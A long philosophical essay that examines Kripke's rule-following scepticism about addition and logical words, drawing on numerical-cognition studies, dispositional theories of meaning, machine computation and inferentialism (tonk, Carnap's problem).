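It is hard to see which natural facts could decide between these views. Clarke and Beck admit that they have no naturalised theory of content that favours numbers over the substitutes, and that the leading theories are not fine-grained enough to help. They prefer numbers because other sciences already need them. They also leave open whether the system represents single numbers, intervals or probability distributions, which affects how exact its content is. Some neurons in monkeys' brains respond most strongly to seven items, but they often fire for six or eight and occasionally for five or nine. On Dretske's definition, such a neuron's firing indicates at best that there are roughly seven items, because it does not make seven certain.

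Rough content still rules out some deviant functions. Preschoolers can add collections approximately, and the system has no known upper limit in humans, according to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*. Someone who sees 68 dots join 57 others will expect a great many dots, not 5. So a theorist could use approximate addition to rule out Kripke's original quus, but not a function that gives 126 for 68 and 57, since nobody can see the difference between 125 dots and 126.

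### Adults with few number words

If exact thoughts about larger numbers depend on number words, adults without the words should have trouble with tasks that require such thoughts. Gordon tested this with seven members of the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, whose number words he translated as "roughly one", "two" and "many". He laid out batteries, nuts or sticks and asked them to put down a matching line of batteries. They did well up to two or three. Beyond that, their answers were right on average but varied, with a standard deviation of about 15 per cent of the target. Gordon concluded that they were estimating and could not represent even four or five exactly.

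Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the work with fourteen adults, using spools of thread and balloons. They found that the supposed word for "one" was not a number word. Speakers used it for a single spool when the experimenters started with one and added more, but for as many as six when they started with ten and took spools away. Even so, when the spools stayed in view in a line, participants put out the right number of balloons in 54 of 56 trials. They were right in only 24 of 56 when the experimenters hid the line first, and in 12 of 36 when the experimenters dropped the spools one by one into an opaque cup. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon saw errors in the simple matching task because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. They conclude that the Pirahã understand exact sameness of quantity but lack a tool for remembering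 it. Other researchers later repeated the simple matching task and again saw errors above three, so the matter is unsettled. Success at the task would also not show that participants have a concept of eight, since someone can match eight spools by putting a balloon beside each without thinking about eight.

The Mundurukú, who also live in the Brazilian Amazon, have expressions for numbers up to five but use them loosely. They compare large collections well but do worse on exact tasks as the numbers grow. American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?* reports that they seemed to approximate when subtracting, while French participants calculated exactly.

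The peoples in these comparisons differ in much besides their number words. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by testing 30 adults from one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom can count much further than others. In a matching task, each person switched from exact answers to estimates at or below the highest number they could count. Pitt and colleagues take this as unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact number concepts possible. The evidence is strong, but people who count further may also have had more schooling or more practice with such tasks.

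In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested twelve speakers of Awetý, who count on their fingers and toes and whose number words stop at twenty. Their expression for twenty means "our feet are complete", and they all said that one cannot count further in Awetý. They matched a line of blocks correctly in about 97 per cent of trials, and gave the right number of blocks for a spoken numeral equally often. On the hardest matching task, which used a recording of knocks, they scored 87.5 per cent, against 93.2 per cent for Portuguese speakers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Although the researchers did not test quantities above twenty and many of the speakers know other languages, the study shows that a finite list of number words can support exact thought about quantities.

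### Carey's account of learning to count

The psychologist Susan Carey has the best-known account of how children get from small collections to a system of numerals. She calls the process *bootstrapping*, because the child ends up with more powerful means of representation than she started with. Roughly, following Carey (2004) and the outline in *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero*, it goes like this:

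1. The child learns "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe".
2. She works out that "one" goes with a single thing and the other numerals with more than one. At about thirty months, English-learning children hand over one fish for "one fish" and several for any other number.
3. She learns what "two" means, then "three" and perhaps "four", by connecting each word with small sets that she can hold in mind.
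4. She notices that when she counts a small collection, the last word she says is the word for its size.
5. She sees a parallel between the order of the words and a series of sets in which each has one more member than the last. She concludes that if a number word stands for n things, the next word stands for n + 1.

Children seem to learn counting words before their meanings. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* mentions that many three-year-olds who could count to five failed to hand over five objects. Children in industrialised societies usually manage such requests by age four. Tsimane' children do so much later, and Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) found in *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* that these children also learn the counting list later.

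Carey's account combines tracking with inference. Small sets give the first few number words their meaning, and the parallel in step 5 lets the child work out what "seven" or "nine" means, even if the child has never recognised a collection of that size by sight. A tracking theory of number needs this kind of extension. Carey does not base the last step on the approximate system, which treats five and six as more alike than four and five and so obscures the fact that each number is exactly one more than the one before.

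### The list that wraps round

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that step 5 could lead a child to a different number system. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the numerals to "nine", know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and have just taken step 5. Fran goes on to learn the usual numerals, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a list that returns from "nine" to "none" and starts again. Jan says that a plate with ten cookies has "none", and that plates with eleven and twenty-one both have "one". She moves to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie, so she follows the rule in step 5 just as Fran does. Yet her system has only ten numbers, and each of them, including "none", comes after another.

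The case looks like quus, but Rips and colleagues explain that it is different. Kripke's sceptic sets two well-defined functions against each other. The twins are not choosing between two lists, because they don't yet know either "ten" or the return to "none". The rule tells them what the next word means, and past "nine" they have no next word. To get the natural numbers, they would need to know that:

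- the list has a first term, which never comes next after any other;
- different terms never have the same next term;
- nothing is on the list except what one can reach from the first term by going to the next.

These are essentially Richard Dedekind's axioms for the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues conclude that a child who knew them would already have the concept and not need step 5.

Margolis and Laurence reply that Jan's case depends on describing the first number words too loosely. If "two" means exactly two from the start, it cannot turn out to mean two, twelve or twenty-two. Doubting that a child means exactly two would be a return to Kripke's general scepticism, which applies to "cat" as well. They also suggest that the small number words could get exact meanings from a simple network in the brain that takes object indexes as its input. One active index would switch on a "one"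 unit, while two would switch on a "two" unit and switch off the "one" unit. Each unit would then mean what it reliably responds to, as on Fodor's theory. This would give a tracking theory exact content for one to four, though they call the proposal speculative.

In *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008) answer with a new list of counting words. "One" to "nine" always keep their usual meanings, but after "nineteen" the list returns to "ten", so "ten" applies to ten, twenty, thirty and so on. "Ten" follows both "nine" and "nineteen", and in each case it stands for one more than the previous number. So exact meanings for the small number words do not prevent the list from looping later.

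A defender could add that each numeral stands for just one size, which would rule out this list. But children must not apply this principle too widely, since they also learn that "Monday" recurs. The principle also does not rule out a list that ends, as the Awetý list does. The child would also have to believe that one can always add another thing. Rips and colleagues point out that ordinary objects do not guarantee this, because there may be only finitely many of them.

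Still, their claim that the axioms make step 5 unnecessary goes too far. As Margolis and Laurence observe, the three conditions concern only the order of the words, and would hold even if "zero" referred to the Eiffel Tower. The child needs the conditions to determine the structure and step 5 to connect the words with the sizes of collections.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, offer another way to defend Carey. In their computer model, the child's leap is a statistical inference over possible meanings, which the learner builds from basic mental operations. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (2025) similarly treats adding one as the least demanding of the operations from which people construct numbers. A learner who prefers simpler rules might then favour a list without loops, because a loop needs an extra instruction. This could well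 explain why most children agree. But the choice between the two lists would then depend on what is simple for the learner, as well as on the collections and words she has met.

### When children learn that numbers never end

In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, Carey (2008) herself claims only that simple counting is the first system with which a child represents even a finite subset of the natural numbers. The evidence supports this caution. Rips and colleagues report that three- and four-year-olds cannot yet get from any given numeral to the next, and that children learn that there are infinitely many numbers only two or three years later. For some time after learning to count collections, children may use the same word, such as "five", when estimating six, eight or ten things.

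Some children invent a loop themselves. Rips and colleagues quote an interview by the psychologist Patrice Hartnett in which a six-year-old said that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. When Hartnett suggested a million one hundred, the child replied, "Well, I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't." The child had heard that numbers go on and on, and took this to mean that counting starts again. So a child can hear the right sentence and still misunderstand it.

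Perception therefore gives exact content for at most three or four things, and only approximate content for larger collections. Counting gives exact content for larger collections too, as far as a person has numerals in a fixed order and can match them with things. For someone who speaks only Awetý, that limit is twenty. English has no last numeral. An adult can produce "six thousand eight hundred and fifty-seven" without having memorised it, because she knows how to build numerals. Rips and colleagues call this ability *advanced counting*. They cite researchers who claim that children must reach "one thousand" before the English number words themselves give them any evidence that the sequence goes on for ever.

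Once she has this ability, she can easily say what comes after a million and ninety-nine, so a loop there is no longer a serious possibility. A sceptic can still place the loop beyond any numeral she could live long enough to say. Counting also cannot rule out extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones, because nobody could reach one by counting. Dedekind's last condition excludes them if "reach" means "reach in finitely many steps", and whether axioms can secure that meaning is a question about categoricity. The loop raises a different problem, which is what settles how the numerals continue past the last one she could produce. If anything about her does, it is presumably her method of producing them.

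## Dispositions, algorithms and adding machines

People never work out most of the sums they could. A theorist who wants more facts about what they mean can therefore look at their dispositions, which include what they would do in situations that never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. On the simplest dispositional theory, a person means addition by "plus" if, for any two numbers, she would answer with their sum when asked. This rules out Kripke's original quus, since she would have answered 125, not 5, when asked for 68 + 57.

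### Kripke's objections

One of Kripke's three objections to the theory is the finitude problem. Most numerals are too long for anyone to read to the end, let alone add. Guardo (2021) points out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* that a person could have infinitely many dispositions concerning "plus" that still cover only a finite part of addition, so the problem is not that people's dispositions are finite in number.

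Another objection is that the simple theory cannot count systematic mistakes as mistakes, because it takes anyone who makes them to mean something different. Suppose that someone regularly forgets to carry, and so answers 55 when asked for 38 + 27. On the simple theory, she means a function whose value for those numbers is 55, rather than addition, so her answer is correct.

Kripke also objected that the theory describes what a person *will* answer, while meaning determines what she *should* answer. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive," he wrote. How serious this objection is depends on the sense of "should". If "plus" means addition and you want to answer truly, you should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Guardo observes that dispositional theorists accept this conditional "should", which follows from the word's having a referent. Several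 philosophers deny that meaning also creates obligations that hold whatever one wants. The conditional "should" still requires dispositions that separate right answers from wrong ones, so this objection largely reduces to the problem of error.

### Longer lives and larger brains

Simon Blackburn answers the finitude problem by taking the comparison with glass further. An ordinary glass would break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Similarly, he suggests, a person has an "extended" disposition to give the answer she would reach by repeating procedures she already uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with exactly the physical properties it has here, but a person could not deal with enormous numbers without a very different brain, perhaps one the size of the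 universe. With such a brain she might also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but nobody would infer that she has the potential to do so now.

One could instead treat mortality and poor memory as obstacles that hide a disposition without removing it, just as foam packing stops a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. Handfield and Bird reject this comparison in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, because at least some of what stops a person from following the rule is fairly permanent and belongs to her own nature, while the foam is neither permanent nor part of the glass.

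Kripke expected his opponents to appeal to ideal conditions. They might claim that a person would give the sum if her brain had enough extra matter and her life were long enough. He asked how anyone could know this, and proposed leaving such speculation to science fiction writers. Fodor answered that scientists idealise in the same way. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they exerted no electrical forces on one another. Physicists accept the law even though nobody knows what a universe without electrical forces would be like.

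Martin Kusch replied that the gas law, unlike "with unlimited memory, people could add any two numbers", belongs to an established theory, predicts values that experimenters can come close to, and gives predictions that physicists can improve by putting the neglected forces back in. Kowalenko (2008), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, finds these tests too strict. Scientists may discover a law before they have the rest of its theory, and restoring neglected factors need not bring predictions steadily closer to the truth. Kowalenko borrows an example in which a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first ninety-nine are equal and alternate in direction, and the last is twice as strong. If a scientist adds the forces one at a time, the total alternates between one unit and zero, and reaches the correct value only when she includes the last force.

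Kowalenko concludes that some idealisations are meant to isolate one component of nature, not to approximate the overall result. The ability to add might be such a component, with memory as a separate one that limits it. He has some evidence from psychological research, which suggests that mental arithmetic uses several subsystems that can operate separately from those responsible for memory capacity.

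This is a good defence of idealisation, but it does not identify the ability that remains when memory is set aside. With unlimited memory, a person who means addition would presumably give sums, while one who means a quus-like function that departs from addition just beyond her present range would start answering 5. Kripke's deeper complaint was that we must know which function a person means before we can say what she would do in ideal conditions. Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, propose abstracting from a person's limits instead. A physicist idealises a pendulum by giving its bob a false size of zero, but abstracts from its temperature by leaving temperature out of the description. Abstraction removes one arbitrary choice, because it does not require choosing among many possible false values. It helps only if what stays in the description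 leads to addition, which depends on how people add.

### Adding one column at a time

Jared Warren developed the fullest recent reply in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), whose title runs Kripke's name together with Wittgenstein's. According to Guardo, Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition:

- A *simple* disposition produces an answer directly, as when someone says "4" to 2 + 2.
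- A *complex* disposition produces it through intermediate steps, as when she works out that 1,091 + 2,906 is 3,997.
- A *composite* disposition consists of linked dispositions to take the individual steps. She can have one even if she would die before finishing the sum.

People have only composite dispositions for enormous numbers. Warren holds that these dispositions are enough to make the sum the correct answer, given what people mean.

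Column addition shows how little each step requires. At every column a person looks at two digits and at what she has carried, which is 0 or 1. She writes down one digit and carries 0 or 1 to the next column. There are ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, so a table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries covers every case, provided that she treats a missing digit as 0. To add 68 and 57 she uses three entries:

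1. For 8 and 7 with 0 carried, write 5 and carry 1.
2. For 6 and 5 with 1 carried, write 2 and carry 1.
3. For 0 and 0 with 1 carried, write 1 and carry 0.

The result is 125. Every entry in the table obeys the same equation:

first digit + second digit + carry in = digit written + 10 × carry out

Ten in one column is worth one in the next column to the left. So when the columns are totalled at their place values, each carry out of one column cancels the carry into the next, and the written digits give the sum however long the numerals are. An ordinary person could get all 200 entries right in an afternoon.

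The table also rules out quus. 16 quus 1 is 17, while 96 quus 1 is 5. In both cases the units column contains a 6 and a 1 with nothing carried, but to compute quus she would have to write 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, which no table of this kind allows. Moving the boundary higher does not help the sceptic, because numbers ending in 6 will still fall on both sides of it.

The sceptic can, however, reinterpret how the steps fit together. Someone who adds in columns moves to the next column on the left and repeats the procedure until she runs out of digits. Perhaps by "next column" she means the column to the left for the first trillion columns, and no column after that. Perhaps by "repeat" she means "repeat up to a trillion times". At one column a second, she would need more than 31,000 years to reach the point where these readings differ from the usual ones.

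Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, calls this kind of difficulty the combination problem. Moving on from the trillionth column may not take the same disposition as moving on from the tenth, because adding requires people to take the columns in order. A person with a wandering mind and almost no working memory would lose her place even among ten columns, and Podlaskowski doubts that anyone's dispositions to keep the columns in order extend to a sum of enormous length. He deals with the problem by abstracting from memory and attention, on the grounds that they affect how well someone performs, not whether she is competent with the word.

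Neil Tennant's version of the step-by-step proposal suggests a more direct answer. A person shown any stretch of a written sum, such as 67 above 15 with 82 underneath, can check it without knowing whether it comes from the beginning of the sum or a trillion columns along. Neither her table nor her habit of moving left depends on a column's position. Someone who followed the deviant reading of "next column" would have to respond to position in some way, and nothing in this person does. People could even pass a long sum from one to another, each doing a few columns. This is a fairly strong reason to think her dispositions at the trillionth column are those of an adder.

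It is less clear that the separate dispositions together fix a single meaning. The theorist decides how to link them, and the same 200 entries would give a different function if the link included a rule to stop after a trillion columns. Warren can reply that the person adding has no disposition to stop there. But she is disposed to stop much earlier, because she will get tired and eventually die. Warren therefore has to count stopping as an interruption of what she is doing and not as part of it. He accepts that his solution to the finitude problem depends on a solution to the problem of error.

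Some procedures also do not divide into small steps. Podlaskowski's example is the rule for inferring "p and q" from the sentences p and q. If p is too long for anyone to read, no part of the inference is short enough for a person to check. The step-by-step account therefore works less well for "and" than for "plus", unless we again abstract from people's limits.

### Which dispositions count

Warren tries to separate errors from correct answers without mentioning meaning. As Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, explains, he requires the disposition to give the sum to meet three conditions:

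- The situations are *normal*, so nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with her general cognitive functioning.
- The disposition is *general*, so she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of those situations.
- The disposition is *stable*, so the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts.

On Warren's theory, someone who forgets to carry in the seventeenth column has made a mistake because in normal situations she would almost always carry there, and would do so when she checked her work. This is a sensible account of slips, but it does less well with mistakes that survive checking. In an example Berg takes from Hilary Putnam, a speaker knows that elms and beeches are different trees but cannot tell them apart. If she consistently calls both "elms", the theory implies that by "elm" she means elm or beech, and so is never wrong to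 call a beech an "elm".

Berg also argues that the stability condition fails to exclude some deviant rules. One such rule requires the value of quus on a person's second, third, fifth and every other prime-numbered attempt, and the sum on the rest. Primes become rarer as numbers grow (a quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but fewer than 8 per cent of those up to a million), so the proportion of her answers that conflict with this rule also approaches zero. Warren could probably avoid the example by choosing the rule that best fits her answers at every stage, instead of accepting any rule that fits in the long run.

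The condition that situations be normal is harder to repair. People would answer differently without oxygen, but their actual answers also depend partly on oxygen, so Warren has to explain why only its absence counts as interference. He appeals to the situations in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. This is much the same history that Millikan uses, and it distinguishes fresh air from poisonous gas but not obviously continuing to add from stopping. Human beings evolved to tire and die, so it is normal for someone to give up after a few thousand columns.

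Guardo thinks there would be a problem even if Warren's conditions picked out addition every time. You may be disposed to answer 125 when sober and 5 when on LSD, and you have both dispositions now. Guardo asks why only the first should bear on what you mean. Replying that the sober answer is the right one would be circular, because the theory was supposed to explain what makes an answer right. He compares this with the claim that stored general knowledge consists in certain facts about the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Neuroscientists can support that claim with brain scans and studies of patients with brain injuries, and he thinks dispositional theorists need a similar justification. They could point out that people withdraw their drunken answers when sober and seldom do the reverse, which gives sober dispositions a special place in how people use the word. Kripke would answer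 that people are sometimes disposed to miscorrect themselves, so even the answers they stand by need not be correct.

### Kripke on machines

It might seem easier to say what counts as an interruption of a machine's adding than of a person's, since engineers can write down the machine's program. Many philosophers have compared minds with programs. Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, just as a step in a program can be the same step whether gears or electric pulses carry it out. Kripke criticised this view in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) describes from a transcript.

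Kripke began with finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine can add numerals of arbitrary length if it receives them one column at a time, because it only has to remember whether to carry. No finite automaton can multiply numerals of arbitrary length, but a Turing machine can, because it has unlimited storage. Kripke stressed, however, that a Turing machine is an abstract program. Any physical device that runs the program has limited storage, sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down. Its outputs fit multiplication no better than they fit a function that gives the product for numbers below some limit and 0 for the rest, if the limit is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe.

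Kripke's main point is that malfunctioning is not a physical property of a device, so it does not help to say that the device would always give the product if it did not malfunction. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program. Suppose that a calculator shows 5 whenever a number is too large for it. It could be a faulty adder or a working quadder. Normally the designer's intentions settle which it is, but nothing would settle this for a similar object that had fallen from the sky. Brains have no human designer, and few functionalists would say that God designed them. Burgess adds that evolution does not provide a purpose either, since hearts pump blood but are not *for* pumping it. Neander and Millikan reject that claim, so Kripke's argument has less force against them, but Millikan still has to rely on her preference for the simpler explanation when no ancestor received the input.

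Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the ordinary account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function. He argues that, with a very minor and natural elaboration, the account avoids Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. To avoid circularity, one has to describe the conditions in which a machine's behaviour counts without mentioning the function it is supposed to compute. This looks possible for many faults, because an engineer can identify a melted wire or a flat battery without knowing what a machine is for.

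Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* presents Kripke's argument against functionalism as a consequence of his case against dispositional theories. In *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner extends the argument to ordinary computers. The same physical event can be normal in the computation of one function and a breakdown in the computation of another. A melting wire, for example, might be how a quadding machine arrives at 5. Buechner denies that the difficulty is only a lack of evidence that further investigation could supply. Users can stipulate what counts as a breakdown, but he notes that it is hard to say which users are entitled to do so and what they have to know. Such stipulations are probably good enough for a pocket calculator, but its content then derives from its users, so it cannot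 help explain how they mean addition.

### One circuit, two functions

There are reasons to doubt what a machine computes besides its finite size and its breakdowns. A four-bit adder is a small circuit that takes two numbers from 0 to 15, each on four wires. If a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0, the patterns 0011 and 0101 stand for 3 and 5, and the circuit outputs 1000, which stands for 8. Totals above 15 start again from 0, so the circuit adds modulo 16.

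Now let high stand for 0 and low for 1. The voltages that stood for 3 and 5 now stand for 12 and 10, and the output stands for 7. In general, a pattern that stood for x now stands for 15 − x, and the circuit computes

x + y + 1 modulo 16.

With 12 and 10 this gives 23, which is 7 after subtracting 16. Both readings fit all 256 pairs of inputs and every physical fact about the circuit. Making the circuit larger or more reliable would not favour either reading. The same problem arises on a smaller scale for ordinary logical words. A component whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for true. If high stands for false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or".

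This result is more modest than Putnam's well-known claim that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails because an object implements a program only if it would also respond correctly to inputs it never receives, and matching the states it happens to pass through with the program's states does not ensure this. The adder meets this requirement on both readings.

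Mark Sprevak uses the example of "and" and "or" to argue that what a device computes depends partly on what its states represent. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, similarly holds that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties that stomachs and hurricanes lack. If Sprevak and Shagrir are right, a naturalistic theorist cannot explain what an adder's voltages represent by citing the function the adder computes, because that function depends on what the voltages represent.

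Joe Dewhurst takes the opposite view. He identifies a computation with the physical pattern of voltages and treats "and" and "or" as interpretations that people supply, so the two readings of the adder describe one computation. A drawback is that two machines that work at different voltages do not perform the same computation, even if everyone would say that both add. On this view, too, the computation does not determine whether the adder's outputs are sums.

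Shagrir gives a further example, a device whose physical states can be grouped in two ways. It has three voltage levels, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we group medium with low and let high stand for true, the device computes "and". If we group medium with high instead, it computes "or". In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir argues that a single system could run different complex automata at once in this way, so if running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, the system might have several minds.

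*Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* suggests choosing between such readings by considering the device's function in a larger system. Suppose the four-bit adder controls an egg-packing machine, and its job is to make the machine pack as many eggs as two baskets contain. When the baskets hold three and five, the machine packs eight. The first reading explains why this is a success, while the second would need a special explanation of how 12, 10 and 7 relate to the eggs. Similarly, a person can show what she takes "8" to stand for by counting out eight eggs. That settles how to read the digits she uses in everyday sums, but not how to read numerals too long for anyone to use. For those, a theorist has to rely on the person's procedure for combining digits and on some reason for treating the point where she gives up as an interruption.

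## Rules of inference and the meaning of logical words

With a rule of inference, a person goes from sentences she accepts to a further sentence, much as she goes from some digits to the next when adding in columns. Inferentialists hold that a word can get its meaning from such rules. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, describe the logical words as the most important test case for this view and its most natural application. It is hard to say what "and" stands for. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may not refer to anything, although anyone who accepts abstract objects can take it to denote a function that takes the truth values (true or false) of two sentences and gives the truth value of the compound.

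### How rules can fix a truth table

Logicians usually give a logical word an introduction rule, for reaching conclusions that contain the word, and an elimination rule, for drawing conclusions from sentences that contain it. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) illustrates this with "and":

- *Introduction:* from A and B, as separate premises, infer "A and B".
- *Elimination:* from "A and B", infer A, or infer B.

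Suppose that inferring "A and B" from A and B together, and inferring either one from "A and B", never leads from truth to falsehood. If A and B are both true, "A and B" must be true, because one can infer it from them. If either is false, "A and B" must be false, because one can infer the false one from it. This settles all four rows of the truth table without anyone needing contact with a truth function. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, attributes a general version of this step to Christopher Peacocke, who holds that a concept's referent is whatever makes certain key inferences preserve truth.

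The rules for other logical words also allow a person to start from arguments:

- *Or:* from A, or from B, infer "A or B". If C follows from A and also follows from B, then C follows from "A or B".
- *Not:* if A leads to a contradiction, infer "not A". A and "not A" together give a contradiction. Classical logic adds that if "not A" leads to a contradiction, one may infer A.
- *All:* from "everything is F", infer that any named thing is F. If one can show that x is F without assuming anything about x in particular, infer "everything is F".

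In *Categoricity by convention*, Murzi and Topey (2021) defend a moderate inferentialism. They hold that a word's meaning is its contribution to the truth or falsity of sentences, and that people's dispositions to infer determine that contribution. Other inferentialists identify a word's meaning with its inferential role. Murzi and Topey think this fits badly with linguistics, where theorists explain meaning by what words stand for. They also insist that the dispositions respond only to the form of sentences. If a person inferred A from "A and B" because she already understood "and", the inference could not explain her understanding.

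### Tonk

In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to ridicule the idea that rules can give a word its meaning. Tonk borrows half of the rules for "or" and half of the rules for "and":

- from A, infer "A tonk B";
- from "A tonk B", infer B.

The rules for "tonk" allow one to infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". From "snow is white" one can therefore infer "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that "the moon is made of cheese". Anyone who adopted the word could infer anything from anything. No truth table fits "tonk", because when A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

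Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that people already have a practice of inferring before they add a new word, and that rules define the word only if they suit that practice. He required *conservativeness*, which means that the new rules add no new inferences between sentences that lack the new word. Tonk fails this test. Belnap also required *uniqueness*, which means that any two words with the same rules are interchangeable in inference. "And" passes, because if "et" had the same rules, one could infer A and infer B from "A and B", then infer "A et B" from these, and go back the same way. Belnap's "plonk" fails, because its only rule is that "A plonk B" follows from B, and "A or B" and "if A then B" both obey that rule but are not interchangeable.

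One way to secure uniqueness is to use rules that work in both directions. Restall (2025) gives such rules for "if" in *Foundations for truth-conditional semantics*. To show "if A then B", it is enough to show B while assuming A. Conversely, someone who grants "if A then B" and A can conclude B.

Whether a word is conservative depends on what people could infer before it was added. The formula ((p → q) → p) → p contains no logical word except "if" and is true on every row of its truth table, but it cannot be derived from the usual rules for "if" alone. Adding the classical rules for "not" makes it derivable, so adding "not" to a language that has only "if" breaks Belnap's first requirement, even though "not" is a legitimate word. Murzi and Topey avoid this result by treating the classical form of proof by contradiction as a general rule about arguments that was available before "not" was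 added.

### Carnap's deviant truth values

Even a word that passes both tests may lack a fixed truth table. Rudolf Carnap showed this for "or" and "not" in 1943. A theorem is a sentence one can prove without premises. Suppose we count a sentence as true if it is a theorem of classical logic, and as false otherwise. On a dry day, this compares with the usual truth values as follows:

| Sentence | Usual value | Carnap's value |
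|---|---|---|
| It is raining | false | false |
| It is not raining | true | false |
| It is raining or it is not raining | true | true |
| It is raining or it is snowing | false | false |

Carnap's values count theorems as true and all other sentences as false. On these values, no classical inference leads from truth to falsehood. If all the premises are theorems, so is the conclusion, since one can join the proofs. If some premise is not a theorem, the inference has a false premise. Yet "it is raining or it is not raining" is true although both its parts are false, while the last sentence in the table also has two false parts and is false. So "or" has no truth table on these values.

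The weather determines whether "it is raining" is true, whatever logicians can prove, but this does not solve the problem. Suppose that it is raining but not snowing, and count a sentence as true if it follows from "it is raining". Then "it is raining" is true and "it is snowing" is false, as they should be. But "it is not snowing" is also false, because it does not follow from "it is raining". The classical inferences still preserve truth, since whatever follows from consequences of a sentence also follows from the sentence itself. So a tracking theory could fix the content of simple sentences and leave the meaning of "not" unsettled.

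Carnap found another deviant assignment, on which every sentence is true, including "it is raining" and "it is not raining". Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016) explain in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem* that he showed that on any other deviant assignment, some sentence is false and at least one two-place connective fails to follow its truth table. "And" follows its truth table on all these assignments, but "or" does not, which alarmed Carnap.

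### Four repairs

Carnap proposed stronger systems of rules to exclude these cases. The logician Alonzo Church dismissed the proposals as "a concealed use of semantics". This complaint matters to inferentialists because a repair helps them only if facts about how people reason can justify it.

Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt add rules for denial to the usual rules for assertion. One may assert "not A" exactly when one may deny A, and if one may deny both A and B, one may deny "A or B". If it is correct to assert truths and deny falsehoods, these rules exclude Carnap's deviant values. On those values, "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are both false, so it is correct to deny both, and therefore to deny "it is raining or it is not raining". But that sentence is a theorem, so the values break the rules. The assignment on which everything is true breaks them too, since asserting "it is not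 raining" would allow one to deny "it is raining", which is also true.

This repair requires denying a claim to be different from asserting its negation. Bonnay and Westerståhl suspect that people must already understand "not" to follow such rules. That is not obvious, since a child can refuse a claim before she can say "not". But people also refuse claims for lack of evidence, and the rules hold only for refusing a claim as false. Someone who refuses both "there is life on Europa" and "there is no life on Europa" because nobody knows which is true has no reason to refuse "there is or there isn't". An inferentialist would have to distinguish the two kinds of refusal without relying on a prior idea of falsehood.

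Carnap himself suggested allowing arguments with several conclusions. Such an argument is valid if its premises are never all true while its conclusions are all false. One may then infer the pair of conclusions A, B from "A or B". This excludes Carnap's values, under which "it is raining or it is not raining" would be a true premise with two false conclusions. But people do not ordinarily draw several conclusions in this sense. To understand the pair, one must read it as "at least one of these is true", which is the meaning of "or" that the rule was supposed to explain.

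James Garson, whose results Murzi and Topey develop, keeps the ordinary rules but demands more of them. The elimination rule for "or" goes from two arguments to a third. Call an argument *satisfied* if it does not in fact have true premises and a false conclusion. A rule is *locally valid* if, on each assignment of truth values, it never leads from satisfied arguments to an unsatisfied one. On Carnap's values, these two arguments are satisfied because their premises are false:

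- It is raining, so it is snowing.
- It is not raining, so it is snowing.

The rule for "or" then permits the argument "It is raining or it is not raining, so it is snowing". On Carnap's values, this argument has a true premise and a false conclusion, so the rule is not locally valid. Garson proved that the classical rules are locally valid only when "or", "not" and the other connectives obey their usual truth tables. His proof assumed that some sentence is false. Murzi and Topey remove this assumption by treating a contradiction as a dead end, from which no reasonable conclusion follows, rather than as a sentence that might be true.

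Garson preferred a weaker requirement, that when a rule is applied to arguments satisfied on every admissible assignment, the resulting argument is also satisfied on every admissible assignment. He showed that the rules then give the connectives their meanings in intuitionistic logic, where "p or not p" is not a law. The same written rules therefore give different meanings depending on which requirement they must meet to be valid, so an inferentialist needs a fact about reasoners that determines which requirement applies.

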